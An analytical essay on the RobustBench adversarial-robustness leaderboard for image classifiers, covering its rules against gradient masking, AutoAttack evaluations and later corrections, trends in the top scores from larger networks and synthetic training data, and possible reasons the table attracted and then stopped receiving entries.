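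RobustBench requires a model's gradients with respect to its input to be generally non-zero. This excludes defences that round or quantise the image, such as thermometer encoding. An attack can defeat such a defence by using a smooth approximation, but the approximation has to be tailored to each defence. Attacks that need no gradients are easier to standardise but usually weaker.

A model must also give the same output every time it receives the same image. Averaging gradients over random draws broke the randomisation defence from the 2017 competition, but averaging alone may not be enough. One of the thirteen defences added random noise to each image and rejected the image if the logits changed too much. Its designers tested it against PGD with averaged gradients and claimed to detect 71.4% of adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues saw that the defence could detect these examples because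 PGD makes the network unusually confident in the wrong label. They instead adjusted each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. When they combined this objective with averaging, every example fooled the classifier and the defence detected none.

The last condition rules out models that solve an optimisation problem for every image they classify. Some defences, for example, search for the closest image that a generative network can produce and classify that instead. Gradients through such a search are unreliable or take a great deal of computation, and attackers usually have to design a special loss for each case.

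The k-winners-take-all defence, another of the thirteen, masks its gradients but still satisfies all three conditions. In each layer, it keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the loss jumps up and down. The gradient exists but is valid only over a very short distance. The designers chose this property to stop gradient-based attacks.

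At each of 100 steps, Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradients from 20,000 slightly shifted copies of the image. This reduced the accuracy under attack of one adversarially trained network with the defence from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. The attack took two million gradient computations per image, whereas AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks together take about 1,900 steps. An organiser could not run that much computation for every model, and would have no reason to for most of them.

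Croce and Hein also tested four of the same thirteen defences, and AutoAttack showed that all four published claims were too high. It reduced robust accuracy from 52.4% to 18.50% for k-winners-take-all, from 34.0% to 1.02% for a method that encourages diversity among several networks, and from 55.0% to 43.48% for a replacement training loss combined with adversarial training. For the fourth defence, ME-Net, a version of AutoAttack adapted to randomness reduced robust accuracy from 52.8% to 26.3%. An automatic test can therefore expose an exaggerated claim even when it takes an adaptive attack to show how weak the defence is.

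### How a model gets onto the leaderboard

RobustBench has separate leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and for different kinds of change to the images. Researchers most often cite the CIFAR-10 leaderboard with a budget of 8/255 under the L-infinity norm. To enter a model, its designers must describe their method in a public paper, which can be a preprint, and share the model's weights, at least with the organisers.

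According to the instructions copied by ecosyste.ms, designers first run RobustBench's evaluation program on their model. For CIFAR-10, the program downloads the images, runs AutoAttack and saves the model's accuracy with and without attack in a file. The designers fill in the rest of the file, including the paper's title, the network architecture, any extra training data and the robust accuracy they reported. In one sample file, the reported robust accuracy is 58% and the AutoAttack result is 53.42%. The designers then submit the details through a form on GitHub, the website that hosts the project's code.

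The organisers repeat the evaluation themselves before treating a result as verified. They may temporarily list a model without its weights if its designers have run AutoAttack, but they mark the entry as unverified and may remove it if they never receive the weights.

Croce and colleagues report that evaluating a widely used type of CIFAR-10 network took 11.8 hours on a single graphics processor. A small ImageNet network took 1.6 hours, partly because the organisers use a fixed sample of 5,000 images for ImageNet. Weak models take less time because fewer images remain for the later attacks. Repeating the CIFAR-10 evaluation with four different random seeds gave scores with a standard deviation of only 0.016 percentage points.

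The organisers run these evaluations on their research groups' existing machines. GitHub hosts the website and code for free, and in 2021 the stored models took up about 24 gigabytes, which fitted into a $2-a-month storage plan. These figures leave out the organisers' time, which is probably the main cost.

With the designers' permission, the organisers also add a model to the Model Zoo, a collection that anyone can download. Designers can speed this up by supplying the code for their network and a link to its weights. The default is the permissive MIT licence, but designers may choose another. Designers who prefer to keep their weights private can email them to the organisers, who then list the model only on the leaderboard.

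Before the Model Zoo, a researcher who wanted to compare several robust networks often had to reconcile different code for each, because designers scaled the images differently or made small changes to standard architectures. The Model Zoo lets researchers load any of its networks with two lines of code. It also gives them more networks for testing new attacks, which they had been testing mainly on the networks from Mądry's group and on TRADES. On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, the three best attacks differed by only 0.03 and 0.04 percentage points, and Croce and colleagues suspected that some attacks had overfitted to these few networks.

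### Correcting a score

RobustBench publishes each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has reported to the organisers. It ranks models by the lower of the two. Anyone who finds a stronger attack, including an adaptive attack designed for that model alone, can submit the new result through a form on GitHub.

In the main CIFAR-10 table of April 2026, RobustBench gives a best known accuracy below the AutoAttack result for 16 of 99 rows. The four largest corrections are:

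| Model | AutoAttack | Best known | Network that it modifies | What lowered the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, larger version | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% | Auto-PGD with approximate gradients |
| MeanSparse, smaller version | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% | Auto-PGD with approximate gradients |
| Neural-ODE model | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% | Examples transferred from the network that it modifies |
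| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | | Square Attack with 30 restarts |

MeanSparse takes an adversarially trained network and suppresses small variations of its internal values around their average. Under AutoAttack, the larger network appeared 1.57 points more robust with this change. But the suppression also blocks the gradients that an attacker needs. The stronger evaluation approximated those gradients, as Athalye and colleagues had done with thermometer encoding. The corrected score is 0.61 points below the original network's. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lowered another MeanSparse model's score from 44.78% to 42.25%, again just below that of the network it modifies.

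The neural-ODE model adds to an existing network a component that computes its output by solving a differential equation numerically. Adversarial examples built on the original network and transferred to the modified one lowered its accuracy by 7 points more than AutoAttack alone did. This is strong evidence of gradient masking. Here too, the corrected score is lower than the original network's. In all these cases, anyone who relied on AutoAttack alone would have thought the modification improved robustness.

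The organisers corrected the k-winners-take-all score themselves by running Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one. The resulting robust accuracy of 7.40% is probably still too high, since Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.16% on a different network with the same defence.

This case led Croce and colleagues to add a warning to AutoAttack that appears when Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. The April 2026 table shows the warning for k-winners-take-all and the neural-ODE model, but not for either version of MeanSparse. Square Attack evidently did not lower MeanSparse's accuracy enough to reveal the problem. About a third of the rows, mostly older models, are marked "Unknown".

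The other 12 corrections are small. In 11 cases, the models' designers had added MultiTargeted to AutoAttack in their own evaluation, which lowered the score by at most 0.13 points. In the remaining case, MixedNUTS's designers used a stronger, adaptive version of AutoAttack, which lowered the model's score from 70.08% to 69.71%. Since MultiTargeted is a strong attack, the 11 results suggest that AutoAttack comes close to measuring the true robustness of ordinary adversarially trained networks.

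The 83 rows without a correction are weaker evidence because the table does not record failed attempts. Readers can't tell whether several people attacked a model without improving on AutoAttack or nobody tried. Croce and colleagues criticised Robust ML for relying entirely on community evaluations, which they thought were too infrequent. RobustBench depends less on outsiders because every model gets an AutoAttack score, but it has the same problem with adaptive attacks.

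### Excluded defences and overfitting

Croce and colleagues conceded that their conditions could discourage research on defences that RobustBench doesn't accept. They considered this less harmful than a leaderboard with some scores that were far too high. They promised to relax the conditions if someone developed a reliable standard test for the excluded defences. The later copy of the instructions still lists all three conditions.

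The ban on randomness is enough to exclude diffusion purification, which adds random noise to an image and uses a generative model to remove it, along with any adversarial change, before classification. It also excludes randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and can provide a mathematical guarantee for the result. This exclusion is the hardest to defend on grounds of reliability, because the guarantee doesn't depend on how well anyone attacked the model. But smoothing gives a proven lower bound on robust accuracy and attacks give a measured upper bound, so ranking the two in the same table would be misleading.

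AutoAttack could also have scored random defences, though imperfectly. Croce and Hein had tested it on six. For three, they averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out FAB. For the other three, whose randomness had little effect, they did not average and tested each at two budgets. All nine results were lower than the designers had claimed, seven of them by more than 10 points. This shows that the claims were too high, but a ranking also requires the scores to overestimate robustness by roughly the same amount for every model. The noise-based detector that Tramèr and colleagues broke shows that averaging alone can fall far short.

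Overfitting to AutoAttack is harder to prevent. The code is public, so a designer can run it repeatedly during development and keep the version with the best score. That version may be more robust, or it may only be harder for AutoAttack's four attacks to fool. This can happen by accident, since anyone who tries enough ideas and keeps the ones that score best will sometimes select one that masks gradients.

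The organisers deal with such errors mainly by inviting adaptive attacks. The MeanSparse corrections show that this can work, but only if someone carries out an attack. An undetected error could be large. When Yu, Feng and colleagues attacked a defence with "dummy" outputs in 2026, it kept only about half of its AutoAttack score. That defence appears to meet all three of RobustBench's conditions, so the rules alone would not have kept it off the leaderboard.

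Croce and colleagues said they would replace AutoAttack if a new attack with no adjustable settings consistently beat it across many models using similar computation. RobustBench was still using AutoAttack in April 2026. Newer attacks have lowered some individual scores, but not always by much. MALT, a 2024 attack, lowered the leading CIFAR-100 model's score from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000.

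### Is the test realistic?

Another objection is that AutoAttack makes changes that no sensible attacker would make. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2021) argues that a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large because a simple program can detect the altered images. The paper's detector splits an image into patterns of different frequencies and uses the strength of each to detect tampering.

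They attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that had no adversarial training, and counted an attack as successful only if it both fooled the network and escaped the detector. The results for one version of the detector, which sees only the image, were:

| Attack | Fooled the network | Fooled the network and escaped detection |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (FGSM) | 95.08% | 0.00% |
| PGD | 99.27% | 0.00% |
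| AutoAttack | 100% | 0.00% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 42.67% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.33% |

The detector also caught every example from FGSM and PGD, so the table gives little reason to single out AutoAttack. These attacks can use the whole budget, whereas the Carlini and Wagner attack and DeepFool look for the smallest change that works. That change is tiny on a network without adversarial training, but it would have to be much larger on the robust networks that RobustBench ranks, so the detector would probably catch more of the Carlini and Wagner and DeepFool examples there. Lorenz and colleagues also tried smaller budgets for AutoAttack and still found its changes too easy to detect, but again on networks without adversarial training.

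More importantly, none of the attacks in the experiment tried to avoid the detector. Tramèr and colleagues call it a common misconception that peculiarities of standard attacks can be used to detect all adversarial examples. The noise-based detector described earlier worked well until they designed an attack for it, and the same might happen to the frequency detector. In any case, RobustBench measures whether a permitted change can fool the classifier, regardless of whether another program would notice the change.

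Lorenz and colleagues have better evidence for their warning against generalising from CIFAR-10's small images. In their tests, detection became easier at higher resolution. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, 11.00% of AutoAttack's examples evaded the same version of the detector, compared with 4.33% at 64 by 64. PGD showed almost the same decline. Results on CIFAR-10 may therefore be a poor guide to larger images, though this doesn't show that RobustBench ranks its models in the wrong order. RobustBench's separate ImageNet leaderboard partly addresses the problem of image size.

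*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many properties of image classifiers, took up the criticism four years later. It uses FGSM and PGD for its main measure of robustness because AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. This choice is practical because the study covers mostly ordinary models, nearly all of which would get similarly low scores under AutoAttack. But the higher accuracy under FGSM and PGD may mean only that these attacks missed adversarial examples that AutoAttack found. The study also reports AutoAttack results, which mostly show the same changes to a model's design or training affecting its robustness.

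A high RobustBench score also does little to predict how well a model handles some other kinds of image damage. In a test from the project's instructions, an ordinary network correctly labelled 74.4% of CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly labelled only 22.0% to 38.8%. However, adversarial training does help on average across all the types of damage in the test collection. Croce and colleagues describe resistance to small pixel changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and warn that a good score does not guarantee that a model is safe for real-world use.

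## What entered RobustBench, when, and what raised the scores

On 2 April 2026, RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 table listed 98 defended models and one ordinary network for comparison. The 98 models come from 68 papers, counting one software library as a paper. The table gives the date of each paper's conference, journal or preprint but not the date the organisers added the model, so a count by year shows how old the research is and only roughly when the models entered the table.

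| Year | Models, by date in the table | Papers | Models, by year in the identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2019 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2020 | 25 | 21 | 29 |
| 2021 | 23 | 11 | 26 |
| 2022 | 17 | 8 | 10 |
| 2023 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 2024 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| 2025 and 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column uses the identifiers that Croce and colleagues assign to downloadable models, such as "Cui2023Decoupled", which usually contain the year of the first preprint. For the 23 models without an identifier, it uses the earliest date in any copy of the table.

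The two counts differ for 2023 and 2024. By the dates in the table, there were very few models in 2023 and ten in 2024. By the identifiers, there were seven in each year, because three of the models dated 2024 have identifiers from 2023. On either count, 83 of the 98 models date from 2019 to 2022, and none comes from a paper published after 2024.

### How many entries were submissions

Many of these models were probably never submitted. In late 2020 Croce and colleagues described the table as a "continuously updated fork" of the leaderboard that Croce already kept for AutoAttack. A copy from that time, within months of RobustBench's launch, lists 45 models. All 45 were still in the table in April 2026 and made up almost half of it.

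Nobody has published the share of models that the organisers chose to test themselves, but the papers' dates and first authors give a rough lower estimate. Nineteen of the 98 models come from papers of 2018 and 2019, before AutoAttack existed. Seven more come from ICLR 2020, which had also chosen its papers before then. The designers of these 26 models may have supplied weights or answered questions, but the organisers very probably took the initiative in testing them. Another eight models come from papers whose first author is a RobustBench organiser. Together these 34 models make up 35% of the table.

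The estimate is higher if the organisers added all 45 early models. With seven of their own later models and one ICLR 2020 network that joined the table after the first copy, the total is 53, or 54%.

The remaining 45 models, from 24 papers, joined the table between late 2020 and early 2025. Outsiders therefore submitted models from at most five or six papers a year on average, and possibly fewer, since the organisers may have added some of these models themselves. A few of the first 45 models may have come from submissions to the older AutoAttack leaderboard.

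The project's public records show that outsiders took part but don't give a reliable yearly count. Designers submit a model by opening an issue, a public message on GitHub. A 2025 snapshot of Croce and colleagues' repository shows 11 issues labeled "new-model". This is best read as a minimum, because the same snapshot gives a total of only seven issues, which can't be right, and the project's news from May 2022 already refers to an issue numbered 59.

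Judging by account names in the snapshot, at least some of the people behind the newest entries and corrections dealt with the organisers directly. An account that evidently belongs to Brian Bartoldson, first author on the paper behind the top-ranked model, proposed a change to the project's code. An account named Bai-YT, which matches the first author on two other listed papers, opened an issue. So did one that matches Melamed, whose MALT attack slightly lowered two scores on the CIFAR-100 table.

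### The last additions

Comparing two copies of the table narrows down when it stopped growing. Carlini included one in *Initial Query*, in a test question that asks language models for the best score in each year. That copy has 94 models, including one from a February 2024 preprint. The April 2026 copy has the same 94 and four more, from two papers published in mid-2024.

Croce and colleagues created the code repository on 19 June 2020 and, as of the end of August 2025, had last changed it on 31 March 2025. The list of downloadable models in that version already includes the four additions, and every other model in the April 2026 table appears in Carlini's copy. Therefore, none of the models in the main table in April 2026 had been added in the previous twelve months.

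The newest preprint on any of the project's lists dates from September 2024. The organisers must have added two ImageNet networks from it between then and 31 March 2025.

Slow processing probably does not explain the absence of later papers. The late 2020 copy already listed models from preprints of October and November 2020, so the organisers could work quickly. By April 2026, a paper from January 2025 had been out for fifteen months. Researchers may have submitted models that never reached the table, but the repository had only six open issues at the end of August 2025, so there was no long public queue.

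The decline before 2025 looks larger in the main table than it was, because some of the work moved to larger images. The ImageNet list, which uses a budget of 4/255, has 29 defended models. The list dates one to 2019, four to 2020, none to 2021, five to 2022, 13 to 2023 and six to 2024. ImageNet entries therefore peaked in 2023, when CIFAR-10 had fewer entries than in any other recent year.

Counting each paper once, the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lists include 11 papers for 2021, nine for 2022, six for 2023, seven for 2024 and none for later years.

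The CIFAR-100 table has the same break. In the copy of 3 April 2026, it lists 38 models, eight of them from 2024 papers and none from later ones. All 38 come from papers that also have a model on the CIFAR-10 table, so the CIFAR-100 table adds no new contributors. The newest papers on the lists for ordinary image damage, such as fog and blur, date from 2022.

### Who set the records

RobustBench's top score rose by less than eight points between October 2020 and April 2026:

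| Date of paper | Top score | Network | Training images beyond CIFAR-10's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | WideResNet-34-10 | None |
| 2019 | 59.53% | WideResNet-28-10 | Real |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | WideResNet-70-16 | Real |
| March 2021 | 66.56% | WideResNet-70-16 | Real |
| February 2023 | 70.69% | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic |
| Later in 2023 | 71.07% | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic |
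| 2024 | 73.71% | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic |

The first two rows are reconstructions, because those papers predate RobustBench. The 2018 model is very probably the CIFAR-10 challenge network. All the scores are the corrected ones, under which the larger MeanSparse model ranks second in 2024.

The record set in March 2021 lasted almost two years. The best model from a 2022 paper scored 65.79%, slightly less than the model that led in October 2020.

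The two records set in 2023 differ by 38 images out of 10,000, a gap small enough that their order might change on another test set. The later increase to 73.71% amounts to 264 images and is much stronger evidence of a real improvement.

Only four of the 28 papers that joined the table after late 2020 set a new top score. On the MNIST challenge's white-box table, by contrast, every outside entry had set one.

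Some of RobustBench's lower-ranked entries had other aims. Notes in the table describe three models as work on fast adversarial training and two as compressed networks. Two entries from 2024 combine a robust network with a large ordinary one to recover accuracy on unaltered images. They label 95.19% and 95.23% of these images correctly, compared with 94.78% for the table's undefended network. Under attack, they still label 69.71% and 68.06% correctly.

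### Larger networks and synthetic images

Nearly every leading CIFAR-10 model is a WideResNet, a convolutional network whose name gives its depth and width. WideResNet-70-16 has 70 layers, each 16 times as wide as in the basic design. The number of weights grows roughly in proportion to

$$\text{depth} \times \text{width}^2$$

so WideResNet-70-16 has more than six times as many weights as WideResNet-28-10. Of the 98 models, 74 are WideResNets, variants of them or combinations that include one.

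The other change was in the training images. CIFAR-10 supplies 50,000, and a network adversarially trained on them repeatedly tends to become more robust on those images than on new ones. In late 2020, the five highest-ranked models all used additional real images from elsewhere. From 2021, researchers increasingly generated extra images with diffusion models, which turn random noise into realistic pictures. One million synthetic images is 20 times CIFAR-10's training set, and 300 million is 6,000 times.

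The table contains enough related models to separate the two effects, at least roughly:

| Additional training images | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, October 2020 | | | 57.14% |
| Real, October 2020 | | 62.76% | 65.87% |
| 1 million synthetic, March 2021 | 56.66% | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| 100 million synthetic, late 2021 | 58.50% | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| 20 million synthetic, 2023 | | 67.31% | |
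| 50 million synthetic, 2023 | | | 70.69% |

In each row, the larger WideResNet scores about three points higher. A WideResNet-106-16, which has about 50% more weights than the 70-16, scored only 0.38 points higher than the 70-16 with the same million synthetic images, reaching 64.58%.

Synthetic images made a bigger difference. The first million raised WideResNet-70-16's score by seven points. With a million synthetic images, even the small ResNet-18 came within half a point of the much larger network trained without any. The next 99 million added only about two points to the larger network's score. In 2023, a better diffusion model raised the score by another 4.6 points with 50 million images instead of 100 million.

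These comparisons are not controlled, because the papers also differ in how the training images were altered, how long the models were trained and other settings. The first million images therefore probably don't account for all seven points. But the 2023 result suggests that the quality of synthetic images matters as well as their number.

RobustBench's column for extra data does not count synthetic images. It marks the current leader as using no extra data because the diffusion model that generated its synthetic images learned from CIFAR-10's own training images. This is reasonable as a description of outside information, but a reader who looks only at this column would put a network trained on 300 million additional images in the same class as one trained on the original 50,000. The number of synthetic images appears in a note beside the model's name.

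Better training methods also raised scores, mainly in the early years. Among models that use WideResNet-34-10 and no additional images, the best score was 44.04% in 2018, 53.08% in 2019, 56.17% in 2020 and 58.04% in 2022. The best such model from a 2023 or 2024 paper reached 57.30%. That is a gain of about 12 points by 2020 and less than two afterwards. Some later researchers were not trying to maximise this score, but the figures suggest that most of the recent rise in the overall top score came from larger scale and better synthetic images.

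Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 91.10% for the leader of October 2020 to 93.68% for the leader of 2024, about one point below the undefended network.

### The same trend on other tables

Synthetic images helped in much the same way on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. In RobustBench's table, WideResNet-70-16 scores 30.03% without additional images, 34.64% with a million synthetic ones and 42.66% with 50 million. The best score in October 2020 was 36.88%, with real additional images. The 42.66% result, from 2023, is still the record, and none of the eight models from 2024 papers beat it.

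On ImageNet, the best model from a 2020 paper in Croce and colleagues' list is a WideResNet that scored 38.14%. In 2022 a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a set of patches, reached 47.60%. A larger transformer, Swin-L, raised this to 59.56% in February 2023. Another Swin-L holds the current record of 59.68%, a lead of six images out of the 5,000 that the organisers use.

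Changing the type of network evidently helped much more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Swin, a transformer, and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, both easily outscore WideResNets on ImageNet. The best transformer on CIFAR-10 scores 57.58% and ranks 44th, and someone who had followed only that table would have concluded that WideResNets were the best networks for robustness.

By 2024, the top scores on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet had levelled off, while the CIFAR-10 score was still rising. The ImageNet figures need some caution because they come from the project's list of downloadable models, and the full leaderboard includes a few models that the list omits.

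### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues presented the current CIFAR-10 leader in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), where they also tried to estimate how far the score could rise. They developed what they call the first scaling laws for adversarial training, which are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predict how a model will perform with more computation. These formulas relate robust accuracy to the size of the network, the number of training images and the quality of the synthetic ones.

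A designer can use such a formula to find how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and number of training images to get the best score. Bartoldson and colleagues found that earlier leading models were far from this optimum and had used more computation than their robustness required.

They then beat the previous record with 20% less computation for training and 70% less for classifying an image. That model is probably their WideResNet-82-8, which scores 71.59% on RobustBench. By the rule above, it has about 30% as many weights as WideResNet-70-16, the size used for the earlier records, which fits the 70% reduction.

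The larger model, WideResNet-94-16, was also trained with 300 million synthetic images. It has about 4.6 times as many weights as the smaller one and scores 2.1 points more. Its score of 73.71%, which the paper rounds to 74%, is at the top of the table.

The scaling laws predict that robustness will grow slowly from there and level off at about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that scale alone cannot practically raise robustness far beyond their result, and that perfect robustness is impossible. Their own gain of less than three points already took a larger network and six times as many synthetic images as the leaders of 2023 used.

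To investigate the ceiling on robustness, "Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies" tested people on adversarial images that had fooled its best model. From this small test, it estimates that human performance also levels off near 90%. The paper attributes this to invalid images, which the attack has changed so much that they no longer fit their original labels. Changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 is usually too little to do this, but a 32-by-32 image contains little detail, and a blurred animal may need only a small change to look like a different one.

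Such images could account for a large share of the failures that RobustBench counts against its best model. That model fails on about 26% of the test images under attack. If people labeled the other 74% correctly and had an overall accuracy of 90%, they would disagree with the original label on about 10 of every 26 images that fool the model.

The finding is a more serious objection to the 8/255 budget than Lorenz and colleagues' claim that a simple program can detect the altered images. The score is calculated on the assumption that a permitted change never alters the correct answer. If that assumption fails for about a tenth of the images, a model that scored 95% would be returning the original label for pictures that no longer show the original object, rather than recognizing objects better than a person does.

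The 90% prediction is less certain than the human result because it extrapolates from models that score at most 74%. The scaling law also describes only the methods that produced its data, so a better training method or image generator could move the curve, as the newer diffusion model apparently did in 2023. Even if 90% is the right ceiling, the leader is about 16 points below it, so the CIFAR-10 table stopped growing well before its scores reached that limit.

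## Why RobustBench kept receiving models: the explanations tested

RobustBench added models from mid-2020 to early 2025. It differed from the other public tests in several ways, so no single comparison can isolate a cause. But an explanation is weaker if another test had the feature it relies on and still attracted few entries. The table covers every test that published a ranking, so it omits Robust ML.

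| Test | Held fixed | What people sent in | Closing rule | Span of entries | Number | What others reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017 competition | 5,000 secret images | Attacks and defences | 1 October 2017 | Three months | 156 attacks, 107 defences | Momentum attack, 1,000 development images |
| MNIST challenge | One network | Altered images | 15 October 2017 for the secret network, then none until May 2022 | June 2017 to August 2021 | 4 outside entries listed, then 12 | The network, as a target for new attacks |
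| CIFAR-10 challenge | One network | Altered images | 10 December 2017 for the secret network, then open | To October 2019 | No outside entries listed, then 4 improvements | The network, as a target for new attacks |
| Adversarial Vision Challenge | Images, 1,000 queries per image | Attacks and defences | 1 November 2018 | Fifteen weeks | Over 3,000 submissions | Attack methods |
| Warm-up for the unrestricted contest | Three attacks, later four tests | Defences | None | January to December 2019 | 2 outside defences | Its example of a trivial defence |
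| CVPR 2021 contest | 30 networks | Attacks | Fixed date | 2021 | Over 2,500 submissions | The five best attacks |
| RobustBench, main CIFAR-10 table | Four attacks, 10,000 images | Trained models | None | Mid-2020 to early 2025 | 98 defended models | Downloadable networks |

### Closing dates and stable scores

Closing dates explain part of the contrast by definition, because a closed contest cannot receive entries. Croce and colleagues noted that the 2017 and 2018 contests had deadlines, so they could capture only the best defences at the time. But a deadline did not prevent high participation in 2018, when the contest received about thirty times as many submissions in fifteen weeks as RobustBench's main table has models. Many of those submissions were probably revisions, since participants sent in about six each on average.

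The open tests are a fairer comparison because they had no deadline either. The warm-up for the unrestricted contest received two outside defences in fifteen months. The MNIST white-box table received 12 successful submissions in four and a half years, or about 2.7 a year. RobustBench's main table gained models from at most five or six outside papers a year, about twice the MNIST rate. The real difference may be smaller, because the MNIST organisers promised a place only to attacks that set a record. The lack of a deadline alone therefore does not explain RobustBench's growth.

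RobustBench's scores also do not depend on who else takes part, unlike those in the 2017 competition. A new model needs one run of AutoAttack and leaves every other score unchanged, so a late entry takes no more work to evaluate than an early one. The same was true of the MNIST challenge and the warm-up, so stable scores made late entries possible but did not give anyone a reason to submit them.

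They also increase the computation needed to change the test. If the organisers replaced AutoAttack, they would have to test all 98 models again. Croce and colleagues measured 11.8 hours for one WideResNet-28-10. At that rate, retesting would take about 48 days on a single graphics processor, and the larger networks would take longer. A shorter test may be possible. In *Less is more*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues ran parts of AutoAttack on four robust models and found that shorter sequences of attacks often gave comparable results with much less computation.

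### Room for improvement

The last two record-setting attacks on the MNIST white-box table fooled the network on two and four more images out of 10,000 than the previous records. RobustBench's top score rose by almost eight percentage points, or 784 images, between October 2020 and the 2024 record. Perhaps researchers kept submitting models to RobustBench because there was still room to improve the top score.

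Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, provide a way to measure this. They studied 60 text benchmarks for language models and asked whether chance could account for the differences between the top five scores. Their index is

$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right), \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

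where $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the best and fifth-best scores, written as fractions. The index is near 1 when the top five are too close to separate and near 0 when the gap is much larger than chance would produce. By default, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the square root of the number of test items, which stops a few enormous test sets from dominating a comparison of many benchmarks.

Applying the formula to two of the tables gives these values:

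| Table | Best and fifth-best results | Index with default setting | Index counting all 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST white-box attacks, at closing | 88.00%, 88.25% | 0.997 | 0.74 |
| RobustBench, April 2026 | 73.71%, 70.69% | 0.80 | Below 0.001 |

The default setting gives both tables a high index, but it treats 10,000 images as if they were 100, which makes little sense for judging a single table. Counting all the images, RobustBench still separates its top models clearly, but the MNIST table no longer separates its top attacks well. Both calculations treat the scores as if they came from different sets of images, so they probably overstate the uncertainty.

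The warm-up fits this explanation too, since its second outside defence had already reached a perfect score.

The timing of RobustBench's entries fits less well. Forty of its 98 models are dated 2021 or 2022, yet nobody beat the record of March 2021 until February 2023. Most entrants therefore joined without taking first place. They could still compare their models with similar ones, because the site lets readers search by network architecture, and a method that improves a small network may be worth publishing even if a much larger network scores higher. A test with no room for improvement will probably lose its entrants, but RobustBench stopped receiving models while its leader was still about 16 points below the ceiling that Bartoldson and colleagues had predicted.

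### Models that researchers already had

Anyone who publishes a new defence has to train a model to test it. Croce and colleagues chose datasets and perturbation budgets that the field already used, so many researchers had a suitable model before RobustBench existed. Twenty-six of the 98 models come from papers written before AutoAttack was available, and the organisers could score them without asking anyone to train a new network. The designers of seven models in RobustBench's table had independently chosen a budget of 0.031, about 1% below RobustBench's 8/255.

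The warm-up required a network that could distinguish birds from bicycles, which few researchers had any other reason to train. RobustBench's table includes models from 18 papers dated 2019, the year the warm-up received its two outside defences. Both teams behind those defences also have CIFAR-10 models from that year in the table. Many people were therefore training robust networks in 2019, and nearly all of them had a model that suited RobustBench but not the warm-up. This is the best evidence for any of the explanations, though the warm-up also lacked a prize and a timetable for the full contest.

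In some fields, a leaderboard could not rely on such a supply. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) examines models trained on satellite and other geographic data. It counts 401 benchmarks in 152 papers, and the three most popular account for only 10.6% of the evaluations. More than a third of the papers used none of the ten most common benchmarks. The number of benchmarks that appear in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. A leaderboard for one of those benchmarks would have few published results to list.

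RobustBench's models also came mostly from ordinary academic publishing. In the April 2026 table, 51 of the 68 papers are listed with a conference or journal. The others are preprints and similar public documents, except for one software library.

A stronger version of this explanation is that reviewers demanded AutoAttack results, so designers had to run most of RobustBench's test anyway. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence. Melis and colleagues describe it as "widely recognized as a standard", and Colwell, in *What Is AutoAttack?*, calls it the de facto standard. Some designers ran it themselves, including those of the 11 models tested with both AutoAttack and MultiTargeted. But those models come from only three papers, and none of this evidence shows that a reviewer asked for the test.

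Expectations were not always enforced, either. Carlini describes a defence paper that claimed more than 60% accuracy on MNIST with a budget of 0.5. At that budget an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so a classifier can label only about one digit in ten correctly. The designers, and anyone who reviewed the paper, missed an error they could have found without running an attack. Pressure from reviewers probably helped RobustBench, but how much is unknown.

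### Entries built on earlier entries

The organisers let anyone download most of the listed models, so people could create a new entry without training a robust network from scratch. According to the notes in RobustBench's April 2026 table, three entries are modified versions of listed models: the two MeanSparse models and the neural-ODE model. Two more entries combine a large ordinary network with a robust one. The robust network was very probably also on the list, since its architecture and number of synthetic images match those of the 2023 record holder.

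The five models are a small share of the 98, but four of them date from 2024, when only ten models joined by the dates in the table. Those four come from three of that year's six papers. Reuse therefore explains little of RobustBench's early growth but a good part of its growth in 2024.

These entries did not improve robustness. The MeanSparse and neural-ODE models have lower corrected scores than the networks they modify. The two combined models also score one to three points lower than the robust network they used, if that was the 2023 record holder (70.69%), though their accuracy on unaltered images is about two points higher.

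### What the organisers contributed

The first copy of RobustBench's table listed 45 models. Of the 98 models now there, the organisers probably tested at least 34 on their own initiative. Outsiders therefore probably submitted fewer models than the phrase "kept receiving models" suggests.

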